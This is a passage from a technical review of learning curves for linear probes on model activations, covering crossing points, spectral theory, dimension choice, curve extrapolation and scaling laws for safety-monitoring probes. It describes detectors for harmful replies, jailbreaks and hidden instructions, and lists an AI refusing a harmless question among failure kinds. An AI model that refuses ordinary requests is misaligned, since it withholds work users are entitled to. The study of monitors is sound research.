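$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(F \cdot \tfrac{1}{n} F^{-1}\right) = \frac{d}{2n}$$

The learning curve, in nats, is therefore

$$L(n) \approx L_\infty + \frac{d}{2n}$$

where L<sub>∞</sub> is the floor. Each weight adds 1/(2n) nats to the loss, whatever the property is.

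Now take two representations, A and B, where B has more coordinates and a lower floor. Setting their losses equal and solving for n gives the crossing point:

$$n^* = \frac{d_B - d_A}{2\,(L_{\infty,A} - L_{\infty,B})}$$

If A has 8 weights and a floor of 0.12, and B has 100 weights and a floor of 0.10, the curves cross at 92/0.04 = 2,300 labels, where both losses are about 0.122. A's loss is much lower than B's with 500 labels (0.128 against 0.200), but B's is lower with 20,000 labels (0.1025 against 0.1202).

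If A had both a lower floor and fewer weights than B, the formula would give a negative number, and A would be better at every n. That can't happen if B consists of A's eight coordinates plus 92 others, because the probe on B could set the extra weights to zero and do as well as the probe on A. Adding coordinates can therefore lower the floor but never raise it, though it slows learning.

The crossing point is very sensitive to the difference between the floors. If B's floor were 0.11 instead of 0.10, the curves would cross at 4,600 labels, and if it were 0.115, they would cross at 9,200. Few experiments measure a floor to within 0.005 nats, so unless the floors are far apart, this formula gives the crossing point to within an order of magnitude at best.

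### Where the approximation fails

The formula needs n to be much larger than d. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derived a result that shows how it goes wrong for smaller n. In one special case, linear regression without a penalty on d independent inputs of equal variance, the expected squared error above the floor is

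$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n/d - 1}$$

for n above d, where σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels. Dividing by 2σ² converts this to nats and gives d/(2(n − d)). For n much larger than d, that is almost the same as d/(2n). It is 11% higher at n = 10d and twice as high at n = 2d, and it goes to infinity at n = d, where the regression has just enough freedom to fit all the noise. In the example above, using this version for both representations moves the crossing point from 2,300 to about 2,400, so the simpler formula does little harm there.

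The spike at n = d can itself cause reversals. At n = 100, an unpenalised regression on 100 coordinates is at its worst, while one on 1,000 coordinates is far from its spike. The larger representation can then look better at n = 100 even if it is worse at sizes on either side. A penalty on large weights flattens the spike, which is another reason to use one.

For language-model activations, n is rarely much larger than d. A probe with 3,584 weights would need about 36,000 labels to have ten per weight. With 1,000 labels, the formula predicts a loss 1.8 nats above the floor, while always answering 50% gives a loss of only 0.69 nats. Real probes do far better because the penalty limits how freely their weights can vary.

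The digit experiment is even further from the formula. The layer sizes given by Whitney and colleagues imply that the probe on the VAE's eight numbers had about 272,000 weights, nearly all in its hidden layers. At 31,936 labels, the formula predicts a loss 4.3 nats above the floor, but the total measured loss was 0.13 nats.

The derivation also assumes that some setting of the weights gives the right probabilities. If none does, the excess loss still falls as 1/n, but the numerator is no longer d. The derivation also fails if the two classes are perfectly separable, because then no finite weights minimize the loss, and there is no θ\* for the fitted weights to scatter around.

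### Directions with large variance come first

The number of weights is thus a poor measure of how much a probe has to learn. A better measure accounts for how the activations vary. In most representations, they vary a lot along a few directions and very little along the rest, and a penalised probe learns the high-variance directions from fewer examples.

Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, worked out how quickly each direction is learned. Their theory covers kernel regression, which includes linear probes with squared loss and a penalty on squared weights. For such a probe, the relevant directions are the principal components of the representation. Let v<sub>k</sub> be the variance of the activations along component k, and let E<sub>k</sub>(n) be the part of the test error that comes from that component.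 In this notation, their result is

$$E_k(n) \approx E_k(0)\,\frac{c(n)}{\left(1 + n v_k / \kappa(n)\right)^2}$$

The factor c(n) is the same for every component. The quantity κ(n) acts as a threshold. A component is mostly learned once n times its variance is well above κ, and hardly at all while the product is well below it. The threshold comes from the equation

$$\kappa = r + \sum_j \frac{\kappa\, v_j}{\kappa + n v_j}$$

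where r is the strength of the penalty. Components that the probe has not yet learned contribute almost their full variance to the sum, so they slow down the learning of all the others in the same way as a stronger penalty would.

Suppose one component has 100 times the variance of another, and n times the larger variance equals 9κ. Ignoring the shared factor c(n), the error along the high-variance component has fallen to 1% of its starting value, and the error along the other is still at 84%.

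This matters for a ranking because the label may lie mostly along high-variance components in one representation and low-variance ones in another. Canatar and colleagues use the term task-model alignment for how much the label is concentrated in the high-variance components. They measure it with the cumulative power C(k), the share of the label's variation that the top k components account for. If two tasks have the same component variances and one has a higher C(k) for every k, that task has the lower relative error at every n. Their example compares two tasks, telling handwritten 0s from 1s and telling 8s from 9s. The component variances are almost the same for both pairs, but C(k) rises faster for 0s and 1s, so the error falls faster too.

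If the two C(k) curves cross, the learning curves can cross too. For example, one representation's top ten components might account for 90% of the label's variation, with the other 10% missing from the representation. A probe trained on it would get close to its lowest error with perhaps a hundred labels. Another representation might contain all of the variation, spread evenly over a thousand components. A probe trained on that one would need thousands of labels but would end up with a lower error. Canatar and colleagues found that the missing variation also acts as noise in the labels, which makes the components that are present harder to learn.

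Curves can cross even if their floors are equal. Bordelon and colleagues consider the case where the variance of component k falls as k<sup>−b</sup> and its share of the label's variation falls as k<sup>−a</sup>. Without a penalty or noise, the total error then falls as n<sup>−min(a − 1, 2b)</sup>, so better alignment gives a steeper curve. For example, curves of 0.1 n<sup>−0.25</sup> and 0.8 n<sup>−0.5</sup> both approach zero. The first starts well below the second, but they cross at n = 4,096 and the second is lower from then on.

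The theory agreed closely with experiments. In one experiment with 20-dimensional inputs and a small penalty, the error dropped sharply at about 20 examples and again at about 210, which are the numbers of linear and quadratic components. A stronger penalty blurred the drops. The theory also matched the error of a kernel regression and of a neural network on 8,000 MNIST images. All of these experiments used squared loss, but probes in this field mostly use logistic regression, so the formula is a guide to the order in which a probe learns the components and doesn't predict the probe's exact loss.

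Standardising the coordinates changes the variances v<sub>k</sub>, which changes the order of learning. So two researchers who preprocess the same activations differently may find different crossing points.

### Splitting the error in two

A learning curve's floor and its height above the floor correspond to two kinds of error that *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang, 2023) measured for 169 image encoders. Usability error is the error that remains even with unlimited labels, because the probe can't separate the classes in the representation. Probe generalisation error is the extra error from training the probe on a finite number of labels. The decomposition also has terms for the limits of the encoder's architecture and for its finite pretraining data, but both were small.

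Two extreme representations show how the errors trade off. If the encoder maps every image to the same vector, the probe can't overfit, so its generalisation error is zero, but it can't learn anything. If the encoder gives every image a coordinate of its own, the probe can fit any training set perfectly, but nothing it learns applies to a new image.

Measuring the terms takes only a few extra probes. Dubois and colleagues trained a probe on all of ImageNet's training images and measured its error on those same images. Subtracting the training error of a fully supervised network from this error gives the usability error. They trained another probe on all but a small part of the training images. The encoder had seen the held-out images in pretraining but the probe had not, so the rise in error on them is due to the probe alone.

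The trade-off leads to large reversals. With all of ImageNet's labels, a probe on SwAV, a convolutional encoder, was 76% accurate, and a probe on MSN, a vision transformer, was 74% accurate. With three labelled images for each of the thousand classes, the SwAV probe was 37% accurate and the MSN probe was 63% accurate. The table shows more comparisons from the same study, where the names before the commas are training methods and "ViT" stands for vision transformer.

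| Encoder | All labels | 1% of labels | 3 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 74.2% | 52.9% | 35.9% |
| MoCo-v3, ResNet-50 | 73.7% | 55.5% | 40.4% |
| MUGS, small ViT | 77.3% | 62.9% | 49.6% |
| MSN, small ViT | 76.1% | 67.5% | 60.4% |
| CLIP, large ViT | 85.0% | 75.2% | 62.9% |
| MSN, large ViT | 79.9% | 74.9% | 69.8% |

In each pair, the encoder that does better with all the labels does worse with three per class. CLIP leads the large MSN model by 5 points with all the labels, is about level with it at 1% of the labels, and trails it by 7 points with three labels per class. Dubois and colleagues divided the encoders into five categories by architecture and pretraining data. In every category, one encoder was best with all the labels and a different one was best with three per class.

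These encoders differ in many ways, so the table doesn't show what causes the reversals. A cleaner test used one encoder, the small MUGS model, and changed only the number of coordinates in its representation. Going from the usual 1,536 coordinates to 384 lowered accuracy from 77.3% to 77.0% with all the labels, but raised it from 62.9% to 66.6% with 1% of the labels and from 49.6% to 57.9% with three per class. Dubois and colleagues also found that the effective number of dimensions matters more than the nominal one. This fits the spectral theory, because a thousand coordinates that all vary together are no harder to learn from than a few.

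More labels don't always change the ranking of representations. Vision transformers had a lower probe generalisation error than convolutional networks without a higher usability error, and larger encoders had a lower usability error without generalising worse. Training the encoder on more crops of each image reduced both errors. An encoder with any of these advantages can be better at every training-set size.

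Dubois and colleagues predicted accuracy at other dataset sizes from the two error terms measured on the full dataset. Their formula, which has two fitted parameters, explained 94% of the variance at sizes they had left out of the fit. However, their estimates require the probe's training data to be part of the encoder's pretraining data. That is true of ImageNet encoders tested on ImageNet, but usually not of a language model probed on a new labelled dataset.

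### How many dimensions should a probe keep?

If fewer coordinates help when labels are scarce, there should be a best number of coordinates for each number of labelled examples, n. *Optimal Representation Size* (Njaradi, Dominé et al., 2026) calculates this optimum for a simplified model of pretraining and probing. Principal component analysis on a set of unlabelled examples stands in for pretraining. The probe is a linear regression on the top m of the p components, trained on n separate labelled examples. The data has higher variance in one direction and equal variance in all the others.

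For m below n, their formula for the error includes the factor

$$\frac{m}{n - m}$$

which is the expression from Canatar and colleagues with m in place of d. It multiplies the sum of two kinds of noise, the noise in the labels and the part of the signal that lies in the discarded components. Keeping more components reduces the second kind but raises the factor, and the best m balances the two.

The best number of components to keep, m, depends on the amounts of both unlabelled and labelled data. With few unlabelled examples, the top components are mostly wrong, so the probe should keep all of them. With many unlabelled examples and few labels, it should keep only a few. With many labels, it should again keep nearly all of them, because there are enough labels to estimate every weight. When n is below p, the error can have one minimum at a small m and another near m = p, so the best m can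 jump from one to the other as the amount of data grows.

With unlimited unlabelled data and n above p, the formula for the boundary is short. Discarding the last few components stops being helpful when

$$\frac{n}{p} > 1 + \frac{1}{S\,(1 - \rho^2)}$$

Here S is the ratio of the signal's strength to the variance of the label noise, and ρ² is the share of the signal that lies along the high-variance direction. With 512 components, S = 9 and ρ² = 0.75, keeping them all becomes the better choice at about 740 labels. With noisier labels, so that S = 1, this happens at 2,560 labels. If the whole signal lies along the high-variance direction, discarding components helps however many labels there are.

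Njaradi and colleagues then tested these predictions on Pythia, a family of small open language models with checkpoints saved throughout pretraining. They took the last token's activations from the final hidden layer, kept the top m components, and trained linear probes to tell positive from negative film reviews. They used the number of pretraining steps as a proxy for the amount of unlabelled data.

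With 2,000 labels, the best m was well below the full width, and even further below it for the later checkpoints. With all 67,349 labels, accuracy kept rising as m grew. Both results match the theory. With only about 100 labels, the best m was large again. Njaradi and colleagues think this is because sentiment doesn't lie mainly along the top components, but the best m also varied a lot between their six runs with that few labels.

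They repeated the experiment on nine language tasks with models of 70 million and 410 million parameters, and replaced some of the training labels with random ones to test whether fewer components work better when labels are noisy. Randomising 80% of the labels lowered the best m, averaged over the tasks, from 185 to 99 on the smaller model, which has 512 components, and from 321 to 147 on the larger one. The best m rose on one task, but that task has only 634 training examples.

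The best m also differed greatly between tasks. On the smaller model, it averaged 17 for judging whether a sentence is grammatical and 221 for rating how similar two sentences are, although the grammar task has more training data. A representation compressed to 50 components could therefore be ahead on one task and behind on another at the same n.

They report that choosing m does as well as or better than using all the components at every training-set size. This finding is weaker than it looks, because they chose the best m separately for each run using the same validation accuracy they then reported. Using all the components was one of the options, so the chosen m could hardly do worse. A fair test would choose m using only the training labels.

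A penalty on the weights can have much the same effect as discarding components, since it limits the influence of low-variance directions without removing them. In Njaradi and colleagues' theoretical model, increasing the penalty narrowed the range of data sizes at which discarding components helped. If a compressed representation beats the full activations at small n, it is therefore worth checking whether it still does so with a properly tuned penalty.

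## What shape do probe learning curves have, and can they be extrapolated?

Most learning curves fall steeply at first and then level off. The usual formula for this shape is a power law with a floor:

$$e(n) = \alpha + \eta\, n^{\gamma}$$

Here e(n) is the expected test error with n labels, α is the floor, and η is the height above the floor at n = 1. The exponent γ is negative and sets how fast the height above the floor shrinks as n grows. Halving that height takes four times as many labels when γ = −0.5 and twice as many when γ = −1. The approximation L<sub>∞</sub> + d/(2n) from the previous section is a power law with γ = −1. Exponents near zero require many more labels. Viering and Loog cite values between −0.07 and −0.35 for large neural networks, and with γ = −0.1, halving the height takes 1,024 times as many labels.

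### One curve on three kinds of axes

Suppose the floor is 0.05, η is 0.5 and γ is −0.5:

| Labels | 25 | 100 | 400 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.150 | 0.100 | 0.075 | 0.0625 | 0.0563 |

On linear axes, the drop from 0.150 to 0.075 takes up the first 6% of the width, and the rest of the curve looks nearly flat. If only the horizontal axis is logarithmic, the points are evenly spaced and each drop is half the one before, so the curve bends gradually.

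On log-log axes, a power law without a floor is a straight line with slope γ. The floor flattens the line, so in this example the slope goes from −0.33 at 25 labels to −0.06 at 6,400. Subtracting the floor from the error would straighten the line, but we would need to know the floor to do this.

A curve that is still rising on a logarithmic axis may gain very little per label. If a probe gains 0.01 AUROC each time the number of labels doubles, its curve on that axis is a straight rising line. Going from 500 to 1,000 labels takes 500 new labels, or about eight hours of work at a minute each. Going from 64,000 to 128,000 takes 64,000 new labels, or more than six months of full-time work, for the same gain. The line also can't stay straight forever, because AUROC can't exceed 1.

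AUROC can also make a learning curve look nearly flat while the probe is still improving. Going from 0.96 to 0.98 halves the number of wrongly ranked pairs, but it is a small step on the plot. Wu and Wei therefore plot 1 − AUROC with both axes logarithmic.

### The floor is hard to estimate

The error curves 0.10 + n<sup>−0.5</sup> and 0.016 + 0.6 n<sup>−0.25</sup>, where n is the number of labels, never differ by more than 0.006 between 50 and 400 labels, which is within the noise of most probing experiments. At a million labels, the first gives an error of 0.101 and the second 0.035. A power law fitted to measurements between 50 and 400 labels could therefore have an error floor of either 0.10 or 0.016, depending on the noise.

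The choice of formula is also uncertain. Viering and Loog found that studies often, but not always, favour a power law with a floor. In one study of decision trees, at least one candidate formula fitted 86 learning curves well. An exponential with a floor was closest for 64 and a power law with a floor for 13. However, that study judged the formulas only on the points used for fitting. Viering and Loog consider the power law no more than a good candidate, and they recommend holding out some of the measured points to test the fit. For extrapolation, the natural points to hold out are those at the largest training-set sizes.

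### Error and data-reliance

Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, found the same problem with image classifiers. They simulated new measurements at four training-set sizes between 50 and 400 and refitted the power law, repeating this 100 times. The estimated floor varied widely, but the height and slope of the curve near the largest size were stable.

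They therefore summarise a curve by two numbers at a chosen size N, usually the size of the full dataset. One is the error e<sub>N</sub>. The other is the data-reliance, which measures how much the error would change with a different amount of data:

$$\beta_N = -2\,\eta\,\gamma\,N^{\gamma}$$

This is the slope of the error against 1/√n, multiplied by 1/√N. Extending that slope as a straight line predicts the error with d times as much data:

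$$\tilde e(dN) = e_N + \left(\frac{1}{\sqrt d} - 1\right)\beta_N$$

With four times the data, the bracket is −½, so the error falls by half of β<sub>N</sub>. With a quarter of the data, the error rises by β<sub>N</sub>.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that representation A has an error of 0.10 and a data-reliance of 0.04 on the full dataset of 1,000 labels, while B has 0.11 and 0.08. The predicted error at 4,000 labels is 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08 for A and 0.11 − 0.04 = 0.07 for B. At 250 labels, it is 0.14 for A and 0.19 for B. B is slightly worse on the full dataset, but it should overtake A at about 1,800 labels.

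The prediction is exact when γ is −0.5 and gets worse as γ moves away from that value. For the curve 0.016 + 0.6 n<sup>−0.25</sup>, e<sub>N</sub> is 0.150 and β<sub>N</sub> is 0.067 at N = 400. The predicted error at 1,600 labels is 0.117, and the true value is 0.111. The predicted floor, e<sub>N</sub> − β<sub>N</sub>, is 0.083, about five times the true floor of 0.016. If γ is −1, the predicted gain from quadrupling the data is a third too large. So e<sub>N</sub> and β<sub>N</sub> are useful for predicting the error when the number of labels changes by a factor of about four, but not for estimating the floor.

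Hoiem and colleagues tested the underlying power law on 16 image classifiers by leaving out one training-set size at a time and predicting the error at that size from the others. Predictions for 400 images per class, based on 25 to 200 per class, missed by 0.85 percentage points. Extrapolating down to 25 images per class from the larger sizes was less accurate, with predictions missing by 2.4 points.

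### Plateaus at chance

A power law is steepest at the smallest n, but some real curves start flat. The parity example in the previous section stays at chance until the probe has nearly enough equations. Viering and Loog built another example using linear regression with 100 features, where the first 99 are noise and the last is the label divided by 100. With fewer than 100 examples, the regression can match every label by putting small weights on the noise. Many sets of weights fit exactly, and the usual rule is to choose the smallest. This puts almost no weight on the useful feature, which needs a weight of 100 to predict the label. At 100 examples, the only exact solution left uses the last feature alone, so the error drops suddenly.

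Probes on language models can show a gentler version. Checkervarty measured a learning curve for a probe that detects whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Its average AUROC was 0.553 with 10 training conversations, 0.559 with 110 and 0.665 with 590. Someone who had stopped at 110 would have had no evidence that more data would help. A flat curve near chance could mean that the representation lacks the property or that the training set is still too small.

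### The error peak near n = d

Adding labels sometimes increases error. The best-known case is double descent, in which the error of a linear regression without a penalty falls, rises to a peak when the number of labels is close to the number of coordinates d, and then falls again.

When n is well below d, many settings of the weights fit the training labels perfectly, and the smallest such weights are fairly harmless. At n = d there is only one perfect fit. It has to reproduce all the noise in the labels, which takes very large weights along directions in which the training examples barely vary. When n is well above d, no setting fits all the noise, so a lot of it averages out.

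When d independent coordinates have equal variance, the previous section's formula σ²/(n/d − 1) gives the error above the noise level for n above d. For n below d, the error is approximately

$$S\left(1 - \frac{n}{d}\right) + \frac{\sigma^2}{d/n - 1}$$

where S is the strength of the signal and σ² is the variance of the label noise. The first term is the part of the signal that n examples are too few to reveal. The second term goes to infinity at n = d, like the formula for larger n.

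This peak can reverse the ranking of two representations, as the previous section noted. Suppose representation A has 500 coordinates, representation B has 2,000, and both contain the whole signal, with S = 1 and σ² = 0.25. A probe with an error of 1 does no better than one that ignores the representation.

| Labels | A, no penalty | B, no penalty | A, tuned penalty | B, tuned penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
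| 100 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| 450 | 2.35 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.64 |

Without a penalty, A is ahead at 100 labels, far behind at 450 and far ahead at 1,000. A researcher who only had 450 labels would conclude that B is much better. With the best penalty on squared weights at each size, the peak disappears and A leads throughout. (The two right-hand columns come from the spectral theory in the previous section.)

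Viering and Loog cite a proof by Nakkiran that the best penalty removes the peak when all directions have equal variance. They warn that performance depends heavily on choosing the penalty correctly. If the strongest penalty a researcher tries is still too weak, some of the peak will remain, at a different n for each representation.

This danger applies to language models because their activation dimensions fall within the usual range of training-set sizes. Wu and Wei list activation vectors with 896 coordinates for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 8,192 for the largest. Their seven-billion-parameter model has 3,584, and one of their training-set sizes is 3,162. An unpenalised regression would be close to its worst at that size, but Wu and Wei avoided this by choosing among eight penalty strengths for each training set. With logistic regression and other classification losses, the peak can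 come at more than d labels.

### Curves that fall and don't recover

Viering and Loog use the term "dipping" for performance that improves at first, then gets worse and never recovers, even with unlimited data. This can only happen if the probe can't represent the true rule and is trained on a different objective from the one used to score it. Both conditions are common in probing, since researchers often train linear probes on cross-entropy and score them by AUROC.

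They count a mismatch between training and test data as another form of dipping. Checkervarty may have measured an example. When Llama-3.3-70B wrote the training conversations from a general prompt, the average AUROC for instruction-following rose to 0.778 with 80 conversations, then fell steadily to 0.712 with 590, a drop far larger than the noise between neighbouring sizes. The larger training sets plausibly led the probe to learn patterns in Llama's writing that real conversations don't share, though the experiment didn't test this. A power law, or any other formula in which performance always improves with n, could not have predicted the fall.

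### Fitting 492 curves

Checkervarty's curves run from 10 to 590 synthetic training conversations and cover three monitoring targets: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. There were 14 test sets, four each for the first two targets and six for the third. Four language models wrote the training conversations, using either a general prompt that defined the target or a detailed prompt that also described the kinds of conversation in the test sets.

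Checkervarty fitted 492 of the resulting curves with a log-logistic function:

$$A(n) = L + \frac{U - L}{1 + (n/m)^{-k}}$$

The AUROC starts at L and approaches U. The half-gain size m is the number of conversations at which the probe has made half of that gain, and k is the steepness. On a logarithmic axis the curve is S-shaped, so it can describe a plateau at chance. Well past m, the remaining distance to U shrinks in proportion to n<sup>−k</sup>, as in a power law with γ = −k. A curve with a small m can still level off slowly if k is small. The probe has made 90% of its gain at 9 times the half-gain size if k is 1, but at 81 times if k is 0.5.

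Many of the fits were too imprecise to use individually. For 68 curves, the fitted gain between the smallest and largest training sets was below 0.02, so the half-gain size was not meaningful. Most of these were instruction-following curves that stayed at chance. For 143 of the other 424, the 95% interval for the half-gain size spanned more than a factor of ten. The function has four parameters, and most curves had only six or seven training set sizes. If a curve is still rising at 590 examples, the function fits about equally well with a high final level reached slowly or a lower one reached sooner. One fitted half-gain size was 3,894, more than six times the largest training set.

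The medians differ by much more than this uncertainty can account for. On Gemma-3-27B, the median half-gain size was 22 for both high-stakes and harmful, and 164 for instruction-following. Across four probed models, the choice of test set explained 42–45% of the variance in log half-gain size. The probed model, the generator and the prompt together explained less than 10%.

### Coverage

The instruction-following test sets contain six kinds of failure, such as refusing a harmless question, contradicting a document the user supplied, or repeating the answer to an earlier question. The other targets have four kinds of conversation each. To learn why instruction-following needs more data, Checkervarty drew three learning curves for each test set. One used only training conversations of the same kind as the test set, one used the full mixture, and one used everything except that kind.

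These are the medians for synthetic conversations and for real ones:

| Target and data | Half-gain size, same kind | Half-gain size, mixture | Ratio | Gain kept without that kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction, synthetic | 11 | 117 | 5.3 | 67% |
| Harmful, synthetic | 7 | 18 | 2.1 | 90% |
| High-stakes, synthetic | 7 | 8 | 1.2 | 95% |
| Instruction, real | 17 | 75 | 4.7 | 51% |
| Harmful, real | 9 | 20 | 2.5 | 76% |
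| High-stakes, real | 12 | 16 | 1.5 | 95% |

(The ratio is a median over individual ratios, so it differs from the ratio of the two medians.)

For all three targets, a probe trained on the right kind of conversation learns from about ten examples. The targets differ in how much other kinds of conversation help. For high-stakes, training on a medical dialogue improves the probe on chatbot conversations nearly as much as training on another chatbot conversation. For instruction-following, most of the mixture helps little with any one kind of failure, so the mixture has to be about five times as large. Checkervarty estimates that this lack of coverage accounts for 79% of the gap between instruction-following and the other targets on synthetic data, and 66% on real data, measured on a logarithmic scale.

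For synthetic instruction data, the same-kind half-gain sizes are not quite comparable with those for the mixture, because the same-kind curves levelled off at an AUROC of 0.84 while the mixture reached 0.97, and half of a smaller gain is easier to reach. But on real data, where both curves reached about 1.00, the ratio was still 4.7. The greater weakness is that the pattern rests on three targets, and individual ratios were uncertain by up to a factor of ten.

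Checkervarty also gives a rule for estimating the ratio before drawing any learning curves. Train a probe on one kind of conversation, score it on the others, and call the resulting AUROC T. With K kinds, the estimated ratio is

$$\hat R = 1 + 2(K - 1)(1 - T)$$

This is 1 if a probe transfers perfectly and K if it transfers no better than chance. The estimate was within a factor of two of the measured ratio for 12 of 14 test sets on real data and 8 of 13 on synthetic data.

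The coverage result means that a learning curve predicts only the effect of adding more data from the same mixture. If the new labels cover a kind of conversation that was missing before, the probe can improve much faster than the fitted curve predicts.

### Scaling laws for labels and model size

Wu and Wei fitted curves over a much wider range, from 32 to a million labels, on 20 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Publicly available safety datasets were too small or too easy for this. On 7 of the 14 they checked, a probe already had an AUROC of at least 0.90 with 32 labels. So they built six new datasets, covering true and false statements, sycophancy, policy violations, harmful requests, jailbreaks, and harmful instructions hidden in documents. Each consists of pairs of examples that differ only in the words that decide the label. For example, one pair contains a request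 for a home printer that can make passable twenty-pound notes and a harmless version about stage money.

They trained a logistic regression probe on the last token at one layer and a probe called CC++, which uses every layer, scores every token, and takes the highest smoothed score.

Their first law gives the floor for a model with P billion parameters:

$$E_\infty(P) = A\,P^{-a}$$

For CC++ on true and false statements with the Qwen2.5 models, A is 0.147 and a is 0.216, so doubling the model's size multiplies the floor by 0.86. In other model families, this factor ranged from 0.76 to 0.93. The "floor" here is the error at a million labels, which could still be slightly above the true floor.

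The second law adds the number of labels. It starts from an error of 0.5, which is chance, and approaches the floor:

$$E(P, n) = E_\infty(P) + \left(0.5 - E_\infty(P)\right)\frac{B}{B + n\sqrt{P}}$$

The constant B is about 3,400 for the same probe, task and models. For the 7B model, the floor is 0.095, and the error falls halfway to that floor with about 1,240 labels. Because n and P appear only as n√P in the last fraction, a model four times as large needs half as many labels to cover the same share of the distance to the floor.

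The error of the last-token probe falls more gradually, so its law has an extra exponent g:

$$E(P, n) = E_\infty(P) + \left(0.5 - E_\infty(P)\right)\frac{B^g}{B^g + (n\sqrt{P})^g}$$

On the same task and models, g is 0.61 and B is about 300. As a function of n, the curve has the same log-logistic shape that Checkervarty used, but Wu and Wei fix one end at chance, take the other from the size law, and share B and g among all the models in a family. They therefore have far fewer numbers to estimate from each curve.

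They also compared six formulas for CC++, with separate constants for each model. Among the formulas with one constant per model, n/(n + D<sub>0</sub>) fitted best in nine of ten settings, where D<sub>0</sub> is the number of labels at which the fraction reaches one half. Its typical error on true and false statements was 0.017, compared with 0.028 for an exponential and 0.065 for a logarithm. Adding an exponent reduced the error to 0.013.

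The shared constant B makes the law simpler but less accurate. Its predictions were typically off by 0.030, and by 0.115 at most. The gaps look bigger when converted into numbers of labels. With the published constants, the law predicts that the 32B model will reach an error of 0.20 on true and false statements with about 1,400 labels, but the measured curve reached it at 4,700. For the 7B model to reach 0.15, the law predicts about 7,900 labels, but it took 16,000.

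The law for CC++ also fits some tasks worse than others. For harmful requests and hidden instructions, the best g was about 0.4. Setting g to 1 instead roughly tripled the typical error for both.

### Predicting the next larger model

Wu and Wei fitted the laws to the three or more smallest models in a family and used them to predict the error of the next larger model. At the largest number of labels, the prediction was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of the 72 cases and within 0.05 in 97%. A straight line through the two largest fitted models, with model size on a logarithmic axis, was within 0.02 in 54% of cases.

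A prediction that is off by 0.02 matters more when the true error is 0.06 than when it is 0.2. The predictions were within 25% of the true error in 72% of cases. Assuming that the next model would do no better than the last one was this accurate in 49%. The laws therefore help, but models of neighbouring sizes perform similarly enough that a crude guess is often close too.

Predicting the whole learning curve was harder. Across all training-set sizes, only 47% of 702 predictions were within 0.02. In a separate test, Wu and Wei fitted the Qwen2.5 curves up to 100,000 labels and predicted the error at a million. Their predictions were within 0.02 in 52% of cases for CC++ and 76% for the last-token probe. These results come from datasets with three random draws per size and 36,000 test examples, and predictions from a smaller experiment would probably be less accurate.

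The constants also depend on how the model was trained. Wu and Wei fitted their laws to base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further to act as assistants. When they trained last-token probes on the assistant versions of the Qwen2.5 models, the base-model laws overestimated the error in all 56 measurements, by 0.084 on average. Anyone planning a monitor for a deployed assistant would need to fit the laws to smaller assistant models.

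### More labels or a larger model?

If a probe isn't good enough, a team can collect more labels or probe a larger model. A probe on a larger model can need far fewer labels to reach the same error. To reach an error of 0.10 on harmful requests, CC++ needed about 560,000 labels on the 0.5B model, 920 on the 7B model and 120 on the 72B model.

Wu and Wei tested whether their laws could predict which of two models would reach a target error with less compute, before anyone trained a probe on the larger one. They compared models by the number of parameters times the number of labels, which is roughly proportional to the compute needed to run the model on the training examples. In their main example, a team has the Qwen2.5 models up to 7B, with up to 10,000 labels for each, and wants an error of 0.13 on true and false statements. The laws predict that the 7B model would need 14,900 labels and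 the 14B model 7,230. Multiplying each number by the model's size in billions of parameters gives about 113,000 for the 7B model and 107,000 for the 14B model. The 14B model should therefore need less compute, which matched the measurements.

The predicted costs in this example are almost equal, but the real gap was probably wider. For an error of 0.15, the measured curves give costs of about 122,000 for the 7B model and 55,000 for the 14B model.

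Over 45 such choices, these were the results:

| Method | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Wu and Wei's laws | 33 |
| Move to the larger model once the current curve has flattened | 26 |
| Joint formula from research on language-model pretraining | 20 |
| Power law with a floor, fitted to the current model only | 18 |
| Additive formula from research on language-model pretraining | 17 |

Random guessing would get about 22 of the 45 cases right. The power law fitted to a single model did worse, which is further evidence that extrapolating one curve is unreliable. But 45 cases is a small sample, and they share models and datasets. Wu and Wei also excluded cases in which the two measured costs differed by less than a factor of two or either option failed to reach the target.

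The cost formula leaves out the cost of labels. If people have to write or check them, labelling can cost far more than running the model, which favours the larger model because it usually needs fewer labels. But the formula also leaves out the cost of replacing a team's current model, which may rule out a larger one.

The laws also helped in choosing between the two probes. Laws fitted to Qwen2.5 models up to 14B predicted that CC++ would overtake the last-token probe at 9,300 labels on the 32B model, and the measured crossing point was 9,100. Across 200 random combinations of model, dataset and number of labels, choosing by the laws gave the better probe, or one within 0.005 of it, 82% of the time. A fixed rule of using CC++ above 10,000 labels achieved this 68% of the time.

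## What does the area under a learning curve measure?

The area under a learning curve combines a probe's performance at every training-set size into one number. When the loss is in bits and the horizontal axis is linear, the area is also the number of bits it takes to send all the labels to someone who already has the representations. This number is small when the representation lets a probe learn quickly.

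### Sending labels with a probe

Suppose Alice has the representations of 64 text messages and knows which ones are spam, while Bob has only the representations. They have agreed on a type of probe, a training procedure and a random seed. Alice can then send the labels like this:

1. She sends the first block of labels without a probe. If there are K possible labels, each one costs log<sub>2</sub> K bits, which is 1 bit for spam.
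2. Alice and Bob each train a probe on the labels sent so far. Their probes are identical because they used the same data, procedure and seed.
3. Alice sends the next block with a code based on the probe's probabilities. If the probe gave the correct label a probability of p, that label costs −log<sub>2</sub> p bits, which is 0.15 bits for p = 0.9 and 3.3 bits for p = 0.1.
4. They both retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat step 3 until Bob has every label.

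This is called an online, or prequential, code. Bob ends up with the trained probe without Alice ever sending its weights. In practice, researchers only add up the number of bits the message would take, without sending it.

If the blocks end after t<sub>1</sub>, t<sub>2</sub>, …, t<sub>S</sub> = n labels, the online codelength is

$$t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\; \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 \hat p_{t_i}(y_j \mid x_j)$$

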